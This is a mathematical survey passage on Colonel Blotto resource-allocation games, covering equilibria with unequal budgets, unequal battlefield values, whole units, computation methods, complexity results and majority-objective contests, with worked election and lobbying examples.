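When the ratio of B's budget to A's is between 1/n and 1/(n − 1), A can outbid B's whole budget in all but one of the n regions. Suppose there are ten regions, B has 3 million and A has 28.2 million. If A sends 3 million to each of nine regions, only 1.2 million is left for the tenth.

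B does the following:

- Two thirds of the time, it sends all 3 million to one region, chosen at random.
- Otherwise, it sends 1.5 million to each of two regions, also chosen at random.

If A leaves only one region with less than 3 million, that region has less than 1.5 million, so B can win it with either move. If A leaves two or more regions with less than 3 million, B's larger move can win in more places. In either case, B wins at least 2/15 of a region on average.

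A can hold B to the same number. It sends 3 million to eight random regions and gives the other two 1 and 3 million, 3 and 1 million, or 2 million each, with equal probability. This uses 28 million, and A spreads the remaining 0.2 million across all regions to avoid ties. Each region gets about 1 million with probability 1/15 and about 2 million with probability 1/15. B again has only enough to outbid the smaller amount in two regions or both amounts in one.

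In this range, B's winnings fall in steps as A's budget grows. B wins an average of 0.15 regions if A has between 27.75 and 28 million euros, 0.133 if A has up to 28.5 million, and 0.1 if A has up to 30 million. B wins nothing if A has more than 30 million. The last few euros A needs to complete its coverage therefore gain it a tenth of a region on average.

Adding regions can help the weaker side, because more regions are harder to cover, but only until their number reaches 2/ρ. The blog post *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* recommends that the weaker side open new fronts for this reason. If B has 35 per cent of A's budget, it wins nothing with two equal regions, 11 per cent of the total value with three, 14 per cent with four, 17.1 per cent with five and 17.5 per cent with six or more.

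### Regions of unequal value

Suppose the budgets are 1 and b, and the battlefield values add up to 1. According to *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings*, the General Lotto distributions can satisfy hard budgets if and only if no battlefield is worth more than b/2. With n battlefields of equal value, b must be at least 2/n, as in Roberson's result.

The condition is necessary because B sometimes sends almost 2v to a battlefield worth v in General Lotto, which is impossible if 2v is more than b. The proof that it is also sufficient uses a result about random amounts that are either zero or uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. Such amounts can be coupled to have a constant sum exactly when no single maximum is larger than that sum. A uses the same ranges as B and has a larger budget, so the condition only needs to be checked against B's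 budget.

The earlier example with five regions of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 seats and budgets of 12 and 9 million fails this test, because B would sometimes have to send 10 million to the largest region, more than its whole budget. If B had 10 million, the General Lotto solution would apply exactly, and B would win five seats on average.

With 9 million, B's winnings still have a narrow range. A can afford its own General Lotto strategy, which limits B to 4.5 seats on average. B can lower its maximum in the largest region to 9 million and adjust its probabilities as follows:

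| Region's seats | Chance that B competes | B's maximum (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2 |

B's average spending is then 9 million, and no maximum exceeds that, so a suitable coupling exists. Each million that A spends now adds the same number of seats in every region, and B wins at least 4.48 seats on average. A slight violation of the condition therefore hardly reduces B's average number of seats, though a large one can reduce it a lot, as in the earlier example of a region with ten of the twelve seats.

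When the condition does not hold, equilibrium strategies must have different distributions in the regions, and no general formula for them is known when values differ. Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm finds approximate equilibria for any budgets and any values the players agree on.

Before this result, Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, had solved the case in which every value occurs at least three times and more than 2/ρ times. In their solution, each player gives every group of equal regions a fixed share of the budget, in proportion to the group's total value, and randomises only within groups. With three regions of 3 seats and three of 1 seat, this works if ρ is above 2/3, while the newer condition requires only that ρ be at least 1/2. They considered the excluded cases "of limited practical interest", which is hard to accept for elections, since few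 electoral maps have at least three regions of every size.

When the players value the regions differently, each General Lotto equilibrium must be checked separately to see whether it is also possible with hard budgets. In the earlier example with twenty regions and 10 million for each candidate, all five equilibria pass this check, including those with lopsided outcomes, because neither candidate ever sends more than 5 million to any region.

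### Two battlefields

The coupling condition does not help with two battlefields, because at least one of them is worth half the total or more. Unless the budgets are equal, the General Lotto distributions cannot be coupled to satisfy both players' budgets. Gross and Wagner solved this case in 1950 by a different method, and the solution has a simple geometric form when the battlefields are equally valuable.

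Suppose A has 12 million and B has 8.8 million. If A sends x million to the first region and B sends y, B wins the first region when y is above x. B wins the second when 8.8 − y is above 12 − x, or equivalently when y is below x − 3.2. A therefore wins both regions if y lies between x − 3.2 and x, and otherwise each candidate wins one. In effect, B hides at a point on a line 8.8 long, and A searches a stretch of length 3.2, the difference between the budgets.

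Three such stretches cover the line. If A chooses at random between sending 3, 6 or 9 million to the first region and the rest to the second, it wins both regions at least a third of the time. If B chooses at random between sending nothing, 4.4 million or 8.8 million to the first region, these amounts are more than 3.2 million apart, so A wins both regions at most a third of the time. B therefore wins two thirds of a region on average.

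In general, A finds B with probability 1/m, where m is B's budget divided by the difference between the budgets, rounded up to a whole number. If A has 12 million, B wins nothing with a budget of up to 6 million, half a region on average with between 6 and 8 million, two thirds with between 8 and 9 million, and three quarters with between 9 and 9.6 million. A small increase in B's budget can therefore raise its expected winnings sharply or not at all.

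*Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) describes all equilibria for two battlefields. There are usually many. For example, if A has 12 million and B has 7 million, B can toss a coin to choose a region and send any amount above 6 million there. A can also toss a coin to choose a region, then send at least 7 million there and at least 3.5 million to the other. These minimums total 10.5 million, so A can keep the remaining 1.5 million in reserve or spend it anywhere. On a graph with one axis for each region, the allocations that the candidates can use fill small triangles. The blog post shows how to find these triangles by drawing a line that bounces between the two budget limits.

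If the regions differ in value, the candidates choose them with unequal probabilities. Suppose the first region has four seats and the second has two, and A has 12 million to spend and B has 7 million. In equilibrium, A puts its larger force in the first region two thirds of the time, and B attacks that region one third of the time. B wins 1.33 seats on average. If B attacked the first region more often, A would do better by always guarding it.

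### When unspent money keeps its value

In 2007 Dmitriy Kvasov solved a Colonel Blotto game with equal budgets in which the players keep whatever they don't spend. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov 2010, published in a journal in 2012) extended the analysis to unequal budgets.

Suppose two firms compete for ten licences, each worth 4 million to either firm. Without budget limits, these are ten separate all-pay auctions. On average, each firm spends 2 million per licence, or 20 million in total, and earns no profit. Budgets above 20 million therefore don't limit average spending.

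Now suppose B has only 5 million. As in General Lotto, B acts as if a licence were worth only w million to it, less than the actual 4 million. In an all-pay auction where a licence is worth 4 million to A and w million to B, A spends w/2 million per licence on average and B spends w²/8 million. B has 0.5 million per licence, so w is 2. A therefore spends 1 million per licence, or 10 million in total, even if it has more. In general, if there are n licences worth v each and B's budget is b, A spends √(nvb/2), unless its own budget is smaller.

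Roberson and Kvasov call the resulting amounts modified budgets. If B's budget is not too small, each firm spreads its spending on each licence as it would in the ordinary Colonel Blotto game with the modified budgets. The table gives averages in millions. Its last row shows a case in which B's budget is too small for this result to hold.

| Budgets of A and B | A spends | B spends | A's profit | B's profit |
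|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 and 5 | 8 | 5 | 19.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 and 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 35 | 0 |

A larger budget can hurt B. If A has 20 million or more, B earns 5 million with a budget of 5 million, 4.1 million with 10 million and nothing with 20 million. If A's plans stayed the same, B would want to spend more than 5 million, but A spends more against a richer rival, so B is better off being unable to raise its budget.

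In this example, the link with the ordinary game no longer holds if B has 0.8 million or less and A has much more. In the ordinary game, A could send 0.5 million to every region against a rival with only 0.5 million and win them all. When unspent money keeps its value, A would not want to do this every time, because B would then stay out and A could save almost all of its 5 million. In equilibrium, A spends the full 0.5 million on a given licence seven times in eight and less otherwise. B competes for each licence one time in eight and occasionally wins one. This remains true however rich A is, so the game never becomes trivial. Roberson and Kvasov note that equilibria with different payoffs also exist in this range.

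## Whole units, more players and the computation of equilibria

Most of the equilibria so far require budgets that players can divide as finely as they like. Lobbyists, ships and patrols come in whole units, so ties happen in equilibrium with positive probability, and it matters whether a player has an odd or an even number of units.

### Ties and odd numbers

The two firms each send nine lobbyists to three regions with equally valuable licences, and a tie gives each firm half a licence. One equilibrium strategy is to send one, three and five lobbyists to the regions in random order. A rival that sends two lobbyists to a region wins only against one lobbyist, which happens a third of the time. Three lobbyists beat one and tie with three, which is worth 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of a licence on average. For any y up to six, y lobbyists win y/6 of a licence on average, so nine win at most one and a half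 licences however the rival divides them. The half-licences from ties make each extra lobbyist in a region, up to six, worth the same, as the uniform distribution did for each extra euro when budgets were divisible.

Sending zero, two, four or six lobbyists to each region with equal probability would work too. A rival's y lobbyists would then win (y + 1)/8 of a licence, and nine of them would again win one and a half. But three even numbers never add up to nine, so a firm with nine lobbyists can't do this. Similarly, a firm with ten can't send only odd numbers, because three odd numbers never add up to ten.

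Suppose A has ten lobbyists and B has between six and nine. A's equilibrium strategy mixes three allocations, each in random order:

- 1, 3 and 6 lobbyists half of the time
- 1, 4 and 5 a third of the time
- 2, 3 and 5 a sixth of the time

Against this, y lobbyists win on average 11y/72 of a licence if y is even and at most six, and 1/72 less if y is odd. B therefore wants to send only even numbers. With eight lobbyists it can, and it sends 6, 2 and 0 two thirds of the time and 4, 4 and 0 otherwise. With seven or nine, it has to send an odd number to at least one licence.

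| B's lobbyists | Licences B wins on average | If lobbyists were divisible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| 7 | 1.056 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.222 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.361 | 1.35 |

B does better than it would with divisible forces because A can't split ten lobbyists evenly over three regions. The eighth lobbyist is worth more to B than the seventh or the ninth because it makes B's total even.

### Which cases have a formula

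Sergiu Hart's 2008 solution for whole units uses the two Lotto games described earlier. Colonel Lotto, in which only the sizes of a player's piles of units matter, has the same value as Colonel Blotto, since a player can always assign its piles to battlefields at random. A set of piles can be treated as a probability distribution over whole numbers. For example, nine lobbyists in piles of one, three and five correspond to a distribution that gives each of those numbers probability one third, with an average of three. General Lotto is easier to solve because it also allows distributions that no piles produce. If both players can find piles that reproduce its solution, the equilibrium carries over to Colonel Blotto.

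In *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, Dziubiński (2025) worked out when this last step succeeds for unequal forces. Let A and B be the numbers of units, with A larger, and let K be the number of battlefields. If K does not divide A, the step succeeds exactly when B is even and at least 2⌊A/K⌋. The weaker side uses only even numbers in General Lotto, so an odd total can't reproduce its strategy. For odd totals, Dziubiński changes General Lotto to require the weaker side to choose an odd number with probability at least 1/K, since an odd total always leaves at least one odd pile.

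If R is the remainder when K divides A, the weaker side's average share of the battlefields for even B is

B/(2A) · (1 + R(K − R)/D), where D = (A − R)(A + K − R).

For odd B, the share is lower by min(R, K − R)/(2D). Dziubiński prints the larger of R and K − R here and infers that the stronger side can do better with an odd B than with divisible forces. A small case shows that the smaller number is right. When one firm has four lobbyists and the other has three, and they compete in three regions, the stronger firm's best plan is to send 2, 1 and 1 and the weaker firm's is to send 2, 1 and 0, each in random order. The weaker firm then wins 1.17 licences on average, as the formula with the smaller number predicts. The larger number would give 1.08. With this correction, whole units never help the stronger side in these cases.

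For given A and K, what is known depends on B:

- **B below A/K rounded down.** The stronger side outbids B's whole force everywhere and wins everything.
- **B equal to A/K rounded down.** Dziubiński solves this case. With ten lobbyists against three, B sends all three to a random region and A sends 4, 3 and 3 in random order. B ties two thirds of the time and so wins a third of a licence on average. If A could divide its lobbyists, it would send 3.33 to each region and B would win nothing.
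- **B above that but below 2(⌈A/K⌉ − 1)**, where ⌈A/K⌉ is A/K rounded up. No general formula exists for three or more battlefields. With ten lobbyists in three regions, the open cases are B = 4 and B = 5.
- **B from there up to K times A/K rounded down.** Dziubiński solves most of this range. He leaves open six cases with three battlefields: 7 units against 5, 13 against 9 or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17.
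- **B larger still.** Hart solved these cases, including equal forces.

According to Dziubiński's summary, the cases in which an odd number of battlefields divides an even A are also solved, but none of the theorems covers them. The smallest interesting case is easy to solve by hand. With six lobbyists against five in three regions, A sends 3, 2 and 1 two thirds of the time and 3, 3 and 0 otherwise. B sends 3, 2 and 0 two thirds of the time and 4, 1 and 0 otherwise. B wins 1.28 licences on average, slightly more than the 1.25 it would win with divisible forces.

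All of these cases are open only in the sense that nobody has a formula. A computer can solve any one of them.

### From trillions of allocations to a network

The standard way to solve a finite constant-sum game is a linear program with one unknown probability for each of a player's allocations and one constraint for each allocation the rival might choose. This is impractical for large Colonel Blotto games, because a player with B units and k battlefields has (B + k − 1)!/(B!·(k − 1)!) allocations. A player with twenty lobbyists and five regions has 10,626 allocations, but one with a hundred units and ten battlefields has about 4.3 trillion. For two such players, the payoff table would have about 10²⁵ entries.

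This difficulty can be avoided because expected payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions. In 2019 AmirMahdi Ahmadinejad and colleagues published a method that uses this fact to solve the game in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a power of the numbers of units and battlefields. The method relies on the ellipsoid method, which is fast in theory but slow in practice. Soheil Behnezhad and colleagues later replaced it with a linear program small enough to solve in practice.

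Their program represents an allocation as a route through a network. Each point in the network stands for the number of battlefields the player has dealt with and the number of units it has used. From each point, there is one arrow for every number of units the player could send to the next battlefield. The routes from start to finish correspond one-to-one with the allocations. A mixed strategy becomes a flow that splits and rejoins along the arrows. The total flow on the arrows that send three units to the fifth battlefield is the probability of sending three units there.

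With a hundred units and ten battlefields, the network has about 41,000 arrows, so the program needs that many unknowns instead of 4.3 trillion. The rival's choices also form a network. Each point in it has a number, the most that the rival can still win from there, and each arrow gives one constraint on these numbers. The solution is exact, and a player can turn it back into whole allocations by repeatedly removing a route that carries flow, until no flow is left.

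Learning methods avoid the linear program. Each side starts with equal weights on all its allocations. After every round, it multiplies each allocation's weight by a factor that increases with how well that allocation would have done. In two-player constant-sum games, each side's average play approaches an equilibrium, as it does in the process that Julia Robinson studied. An allocation's weight is a product of one factor per battlefield, so the computer can draw an allocation one battlefield at a time without storing trillions of weights. In 2023, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues developed faster ways of drawing allocations. Their running time grows with the number of digits in the budgets rather than with the budgets themselves, but the resulting equilibrium is approximate.

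### Why a finer grid may not help

These methods suggest an obvious approach to divisible budgets: round everything to the nearest thousand euros and solve the resulting game. The 1/12 gain mentioned earlier shows what can go wrong. Suppose A has 3 million euros and B has 2 million, for two equally valuable regions. In one equilibrium of the game in thousands, B sends nothing, 1 million or 2 million to the first region with equal probability, and the rest to the second. A does the following:

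| A's spending in the first region | In the second region | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 2,001,000 | 1/3 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,999,000 | 1/6 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/3 |
| 2,001,000 | 999,000 | 1/6 |

B can beat A's 999,000 in the first region and 1,000,000 in the second by spending 999,500 and 1,000,500. In whole thousands, it would need 2,001,000, which is more than it has. The rounded game therefore excludes B's best reply, and B wins a third of the total value instead of 5/12. Rounding to single euros or cents changes nothing, because the gaps between A's amounts shrink at the same rate as B's steps.

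Bichler and Ghosh prove this for one particular equilibrium of the rounded game. Other equilibria may do better, but nobody has shown how to find one that always does.

Their own general method rounds probabilities instead of amounts. It takes the distribution of a player's spending in each region and moves every amount down to one of a limited number of percentiles. This never breaks the budget, and it barely changes the rival's chances of winning, however far apart the amounts are. For each amount on the resulting short list, the rival has only two sensible choices, to match it or to exceed it slightly. A combination of these choices fits the rival's budget if the listed amounts add up to less than the budget, or to exactly the budget if the rival exceeds none of them. A finite list of replies therefore covers all possible deviations, including the one that the grid of thousands missed.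 The algorithm then uses a learning procedure like the one above, and builds the strategy only from allocations that respect the budget.

The method works for any budgets and any battlefield values on which the players agree. For any margin ε, it finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε of the total value by switching, and its running time grows polynomially with the input size and 1/ε. No earlier method did this for every case. The guarantee is so far mainly theoretical, because with a margin of 1 per cent and at least a hundred battlefields, the main term in the bound on the running time is about 10¹⁴ steps, before constants and logarithms.

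When no battlefield is worth too much relative to the weaker budget, the General Lotto distributions fit within hard budgets, and Bichler and Ghosh draw allocations from an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields. Take again ten equal regions, with 20 million euros for A and 9 million for B. B should enter each region with probability 0.45 and then spend any amount up to 4 million, evenly spread. To draw one allocation, the algorithm does three things:

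- It changes the ten probabilities at random, two at a time, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, until at most one of them lies strictly between 0 and 1. B then enters four regions for certain and a fifth with probability 1/2. Averaged over many draws, each region's chance is still 0.45.
- It joins the four certain regions into two pairs and treats each pair as one region with a range from nothing to 8 million. Later it splits each pair's money equally.
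- It draws amounts for the two pairs and the fifth region from a mixture of line segments on which the total is always exactly 9 million.

Earlier methods could only approximate the last step. Some cases require coupling four amounts instead of three, which takes a longer construction. The same procedure works for players who value the regions differently if one of their General Lotto equilibria fits within the hard budgets.

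### More than two players

With three or more players, a player wins a battlefield only by allocating more to it than every rival. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* by Boix-Adserà and colleagues treats the symmetric case, in which all players have the same budget and agree on the value of each battlefield. Suppose three candidates with 9 million euros each compete for nine equal regions. If each rival spends at most x million in a region with probability √(x/3), then spending x million beats both rivals with probability x/3. A budget of 9 million therefore wins at most three regions on average, which is an equal share of the nine. The same calculation applies to three equal firms in an all-pay auction.

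The candidates now spread their money less evenly than two candidates would. Each spends an average of 1 million in a given region, but spends under 0.75 million half of the time and more than 2 million about 18 per cent of the time. The difficult part is again to couple the amounts across regions so that they always add up to the budget. Boix-Adserà and colleagues constructed procedures that draw such allocations for several combinations of numbers of players and battlefields.

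Without symmetry, the two-player methods fail for three or more players. The linear program relies on von Neumann's theorem, which covers only two players and does not extend to three, even if their payoffs add up to a constant. Equilibria may also need irrational probabilities even when all budgets and values are whole numbers, so a computer can at best approximate such equilibria. If the players also value the battlefields differently, the results of autumn 2026 suggest that no fast general method exists.

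### What makes an equilibrium hard to find

Those results use PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. A solution exists because a chain of simple steps from a known starting point must end somewhere, but the chain may be extremely long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The class includes the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game written out as a table. Researchers have looked for a fast method for this problem for decades without success, but nobody has proved that none exists.

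Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that computing Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard even with two players and two battlefields if the players' payoffs are not strictly opposed. In their games, a player's payoff on a battlefield may rise in up to three steps as it sends more units. Sending more units never lowers the player's own payoff or raises the rival's.

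The proof starts from table games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and each player has at most three 1s in any row or column. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for these games, and the proof turns them into contests. A player with four units and two battlefields has five allocations, one for each row of a five-row table. Suppose that, for some choice by the rival, the rows should pay 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. One battlefield can't produce these payoffs, because sending more units there never lowers the payoff. But they are the sum of a rising series that never falls (0, 1, 1, 1, 2) and a falling series that never rises (0, 0, 0, −1, −1). The rising series goes to the battlefield where later rows send more units, and the falling series to the other, where they send fewer. To ensure that the rival's units never raise the player's payoff on the battlefield they are sent to, Pollatos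 and Kontogiannis subtract a large enough amount on the first battlefield for each unit that the rival sends there and add the same amount on the second. These amounts cancel in the total, so the contest has the same equilibria as the table game.

This trick needs payoffs that are richer than winning or losing. With more battlefields, it is enough to use payoffs with a single threshold, where a player earns something for reaching a certain number of units and a bonus if the rival falls short of that number. Pollatos and Kontogiannis leave open the case closest to the ordinary game, in which two players value the battlefields differently and the larger number of units wins each one. Payoffs that are not directly opposed do not always make the game hard. Kaźmierowski showed that a Colonel Blotto game in which units cost money is equivalent to a constant-sum game with an extra battlefield.

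Computing an equilibrium under the larger-wins rule is hard with five players if they have their own battlefield values and split ties equally. The proof again starts from a table game and includes a battlefield for each cell of the table. One player's worthwhile plans each fill a complete row of cells, and another's each fill a complete column. The two players tie in the single cell where their plans meet, and what each loses by sharing that battlefield encodes its payoff in the table. Pollatos and Kontogiannis choose the number of units each cell requires so that a player's total determines how many cells it has filled, the sum of their row numbers and the sum of the squares of those numbers. Only the cells of one row can match all three numbers for that row. Two more players compete for the cells and make half-filled rows unprofitable, and a fifth controls how often the first two play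 rows and columns.

At about the same time, Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, reached a similar result for many players with at most three units each. A player with three units who values two battlefields sends two units to one and one to the other, and so acts like a switch. Players with one or two units respond to the switches and influence other players, so that the whole game imitates a logic circuit. Each player has few possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players' incentives interact.

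If every player has a single unit, each picks one battlefield and shares it with anyone else who picked it. These games have pure equilibria that a computer can find quickly. The case of two units each remains open.

The tie rule matters as much as the number of units:

| Rule for ties | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Everyone who ties for the top gets the full value | Easy, and a pure equilibrium exists |
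| Those who tie share the value equally | PPAD-hard with five players, or with many players who have three units each |
| Those who tie get unequal shares | PPAD-hard with many players, even if each has one unit and all agree on the values |

Suppose three firms have 20, 12 and 6 lobbyists for five regions, and every firm that ties for the top in a region gets a full licence there. The largest firm can send 16 lobbyists to the first region and one to each of the others. The other two firms also send one to each of those four regions and put the rest in the first, where they lose. No firm can gain by deviating, because the largest already has every licence and the others have too few lobbyists to match its 16 in the first region. If tied firms shared the prize, the largest firm would want to send a second lobbyist to a region where it ties, and the firms would start outbidding each other again.

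PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case. The proofs use elaborately constructed games, so a contest between a few real rivals with small budgets may still be easy to solve. But the results weaken the case for using equilibrium to predict behavior in large games with several players, since it is hard to see how rivals would settle on an equilibrium that no known method can find efficiently.

Learning methods quickly find a weaker solution, an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan for all players in which nobody gains by committing in advance to a fixed allocation instead. For two players with many battlefields, the rescaled independent draws described earlier are another option. *Approximate Equilibria in Non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto and Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) shows that these strategies remain an approximate equilibrium when luck plays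 a small part on each battlefield, with an error that shrinks as the number of battlefields grows and the role of luck decreases.

### Battlefields that host games of their own

In practice, the number of units rarely decides a battle alone. A political party, for example, first divides its money among states, and each state campaign then decides how to spend its share. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) adds this second stage. After dividing their units, the players play a separate constant-sum game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on how many units both sides sent there. Neither player sees how many units the rival sent.

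The network method still works for whole units when payoffs add up across battlefields. In the version by Afiouni and colleagues, each unknown is the probability that a player sends a given number of units to a battlefield and then chooses a given action there. The expected payoff is again a sum of products of one player's unknowns with the other's, so an equilibrium exists and a linear program finds it in polynomial time.

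An equilibrium may not exist if only the worst-off battlefield counts, even when each side has just two allocations. Suppose a defender and an attacker have one unit each for two regions, and a region falls if the attacker goes there and the defender does not. Let the score be the survival chance of the region more likely to fall. A defender who tosses a coin secures a score of 1/2, because the attacker's best reply is to pick one region for certain. But then the defender wants to go to that region too, which raises the score to 1, and the attacker wants to switch. An attacker who tosses a coin can only hold the score down to 3/4. Since 1/2 and 3/4 differ, this game has no equilibrium.

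Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply because the score compares the regions only after averaging over the random choices, and so is not itself an average over outcomes. The attacker therefore does worse by spreading its risk. Afiouni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium does exist, and can be computed with a linear program, if only the defender allocates units and the attacker just chooses its actions on the battlefields.

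## Contests for a majority of battlefields

The Colonel Blotto games described so far reward a player for every battlefield won. This suits firms collecting licences better than presidential candidates, who need only a majority of the electoral votes. Under the majority objective, a player receives a fixed prize for winning more than half of the battlefields, or more than half of their total value if the values differ, and otherwise gets nothing. The player therefore maximises the probability of winning a majority, rather than the expected value of the battlefields won, as under a count objective.

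Kovenock and Roberson treat the majority as one of several possible thresholds. The strictest is the weakest-link objective, under which a player must win every battlefield. According to *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015), the objective in Borel's original game was to win a majority of battlefields, and later authors switched to maximizing the number of battlefields won.

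### Where the two objectives agree

When two candidates with 9 million euros each compete for three equal regions and both spend everything, neither can outspend the other in all three, so one wins two regions and the other wins one. A candidate's expected number of regions is therefore 1 plus the probability of a majority, and any strategy that maximises one maximises the other. This also holds when coin tosses settle ties. If one region ties, the candidates split the other two and the toss decides the majority. If two tie, so does the third, and each candidate has an even chance of a majority. The disk solution and the other equilibria for equal budgets therefore also apply to the majority contest.

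They also apply when the three regions have 5, 4 and 3 seats, because any two regions make a majority. Candidates who want as many seats as possible spend on average 5/12 of their money in the largest region, compared with a third for candidates who want a majority.

When budgets are unequal, maximising the expected number of regions is no longer the same as maximising the probability of a majority. The richer candidate, A, can now win all three regions, so A's expected number of regions is 1 plus the probability of a majority plus the probability of winning all three. The third region adds to this total but is worth nothing extra to a candidate who needs only two. Suppose A has 12 million and B has 7 million. To maximise the expected number of regions, A has to randomise. If A always sent 4 million to each region, B could take one for certain, whereas A's equilibrium strategy concedes only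 0.86 regions on average. If A needs only a majority, A can concede one region, and the even split wins every time because B would need more than 8 million to win two.

A can guarantee a majority of n equal regions if its budget is more than n/⌈n/2⌉ times B's, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Barelli and colleagues credit this result to Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson, who called the ratio the hurdle factor. It is 1.5 for three regions, 1.67 for five and 1.96 for 51. To guarantee every region, A needs n times B's budget.

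Smaller advantages also have more effect in majority contests. In the earlier example of four lobbyists against three in three regions, the stronger firm wins 61 per cent of the licences on average. If only a majority counts, the same two plans are still optimal, and the stronger firm wins a majority three times in four.

With five regions, a strategy that is optimal for the number of regions won can be beaten when the goal is a majority, even if the budgets are equal. If each candidate has 15 million, the equilibrium of the count game spreads the amount for each region evenly between 0 and 6 million. One way is to split 6 million at random between two regions and divide the other 9 million among the remaining three with the two-segment method. A rival who sends 5 million to each of three random regions wins each of them five times in six. The rival wins 2.5 regions on average, exactly half,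 but wins all three, and therefore a majority, 55 per cent of the time.

The rival fails if the candidate has put more than 5 million into any of the three targeted regions. Sometimes the candidate has put that much into two regions, and the rival may then lose both in the same round, which is no worse for it than losing one. Unlike in the count game, a player's payoff therefore depends on how it couples its amounts across regions, so good marginal distributions are not enough.

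The count solution does even worse when regions have unequal values. Suppose one region has two seats, three regions have one seat each, and each candidate has 5 million. Under the count solution, a candidate chooses an amount uniformly at random between 0 and 4 million for the large region and between 0 and 2 million for each small one. Montero and colleagues point out that a rival can send 3 million to the large region and 2 million to a small one. This wins the small region for certain and the large one three times in four, and the two together make a majority.

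### What theory has established

According to Duffy and Matros's *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (2017), James Snyder first compared the two objectives in 1989. In his election model, all districts count equally, and the parties choose how much to spend and bear the cost instead of dividing fixed budgets. Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn later applied his framework to candidates who advertise in many districts, either all at once or one after another.

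Szentes and Rosenthal (2003), in *Three-object two-bidder simultaneous auctions*, solved the larger-wins case with three identical objects when a bidder needs two. A bidder who wins only one gets nothing for it, and a third adds nothing. In their basic version, bidders pay only for the objects they win, but the solution also covers bidders who pay either way. Suppose that two of three licences are together worth 10 million euros to each of two firms. Each firm can then do the following:

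- Take the tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and pick a random point on its surface, with equal areas equally likely.
- Square the three coordinates of the point and spend 5 million times each result on the corresponding licence.

When only winners pay, a bid of X wins with probability X, so the bidder pays X² on average. Squaring these bids therefore gives the corresponding bids when losers pay too.

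Any two coordinates of the point are independent, and each is evenly spread between 0 and 1. A rival who learned what the firm was spending on one licence would therefore learn nothing about either of the others taken singly, but one who knew two of the amounts could narrow the third down to two possibilities. Each firm breaks even on average. For example, spending 5 million on each of two licences wins for certain but costs 10 million, the whole prize, while spending 1.25 million on each of the three costs 3.75 million and wins 3/8 of the time. A quarter of the time, one firm wins all three licences and so has paid for one it didn't need.

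For fixed budgets, Barelli and colleagues show that their general result on ties applies to the majority game for any budgets and battlefield values, so the game's value is the same under every tie-breaking rule. To get an exact equilibrium, they had to replace the usual coin toss. Suppose A has 12 million, B has 10 million, and they compete for three equal regions. If A sends 2, 5 and 5 million and B sends 0, 5 and 5 million, coin tosses give B both tied regions, and therefore the majority, a quarter of the time. If B shifts any money, it loses. An exact tie may therefore give B a payoff that it can't approximate with nearby allocations. Their rule gives the victory to A, who needs only one of the two tied regions. When the battlefields are equal and the ratio of the budgets is below the hurdle factor, they also find an equilibrium in which ties have probability zero. *Supplement to “Competition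 for a Majority”* (2014) extends the existence result to an even number of equal battlefields, where the contest can end in a draw.

These proofs don't construct the strategies. None of the works described here gives a formula for the following cases, which appear to remain unsolved:

- **Three equal battlefields, with one budget up to 1.5 times the other.** A value exists, but there is no general expression for how often the richer side wins.
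- **Five or more equal battlefields.** With equal budgets each side wins half the time by symmetry, but the equilibrium strategies are unknown.
- **Battlefields of unequal value that do not reduce to three equal ones.** In 2015 Montero and colleagues knew of only a few numerical results, all by Young.

A computer can solve small cases in which players allocate resources in whole units. The network method from the count game doesn't apply directly, because it relies on payoffs that add up across battlefields.

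### When each battlefield is a lottery

The majority objective is easier to analyse if luck plays a part on each battlefield. In Friedman's version of the count game, the lottery rule decides each battlefield, and players spend in proportion to the battlefields' values. Mark Lake solved the majority version under the same rule for equal budgets in 1978.

If both players spend the same amount x on a battlefield, each has an even chance of winning it, and extra spending raises a player's chance at the rate 1/(4x). The battlefield affects the overall result only if it is pivotal, meaning that the player has a majority with it and not without it. If this happens with probability q, extra spending there raises the player's chance of a majority at the rate q/(4x). In equilibrium this rate is the same on every battlefield, so x is proportional to q. The resulting shares of spending are known as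 the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

Duffy and Matros (2015), also titled *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, extended the theory to unequal budgets and found that the shares then generally differ from the index. The richer player has a better than even chance of winning each battlefield, which changes how often each one is pivotal. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) let the players fight the battles one after another. For a large class of contest success functions, each player spends the same amount on every battle until one side has a majority, so the current score doesn't affect the chance of winning the next battle.

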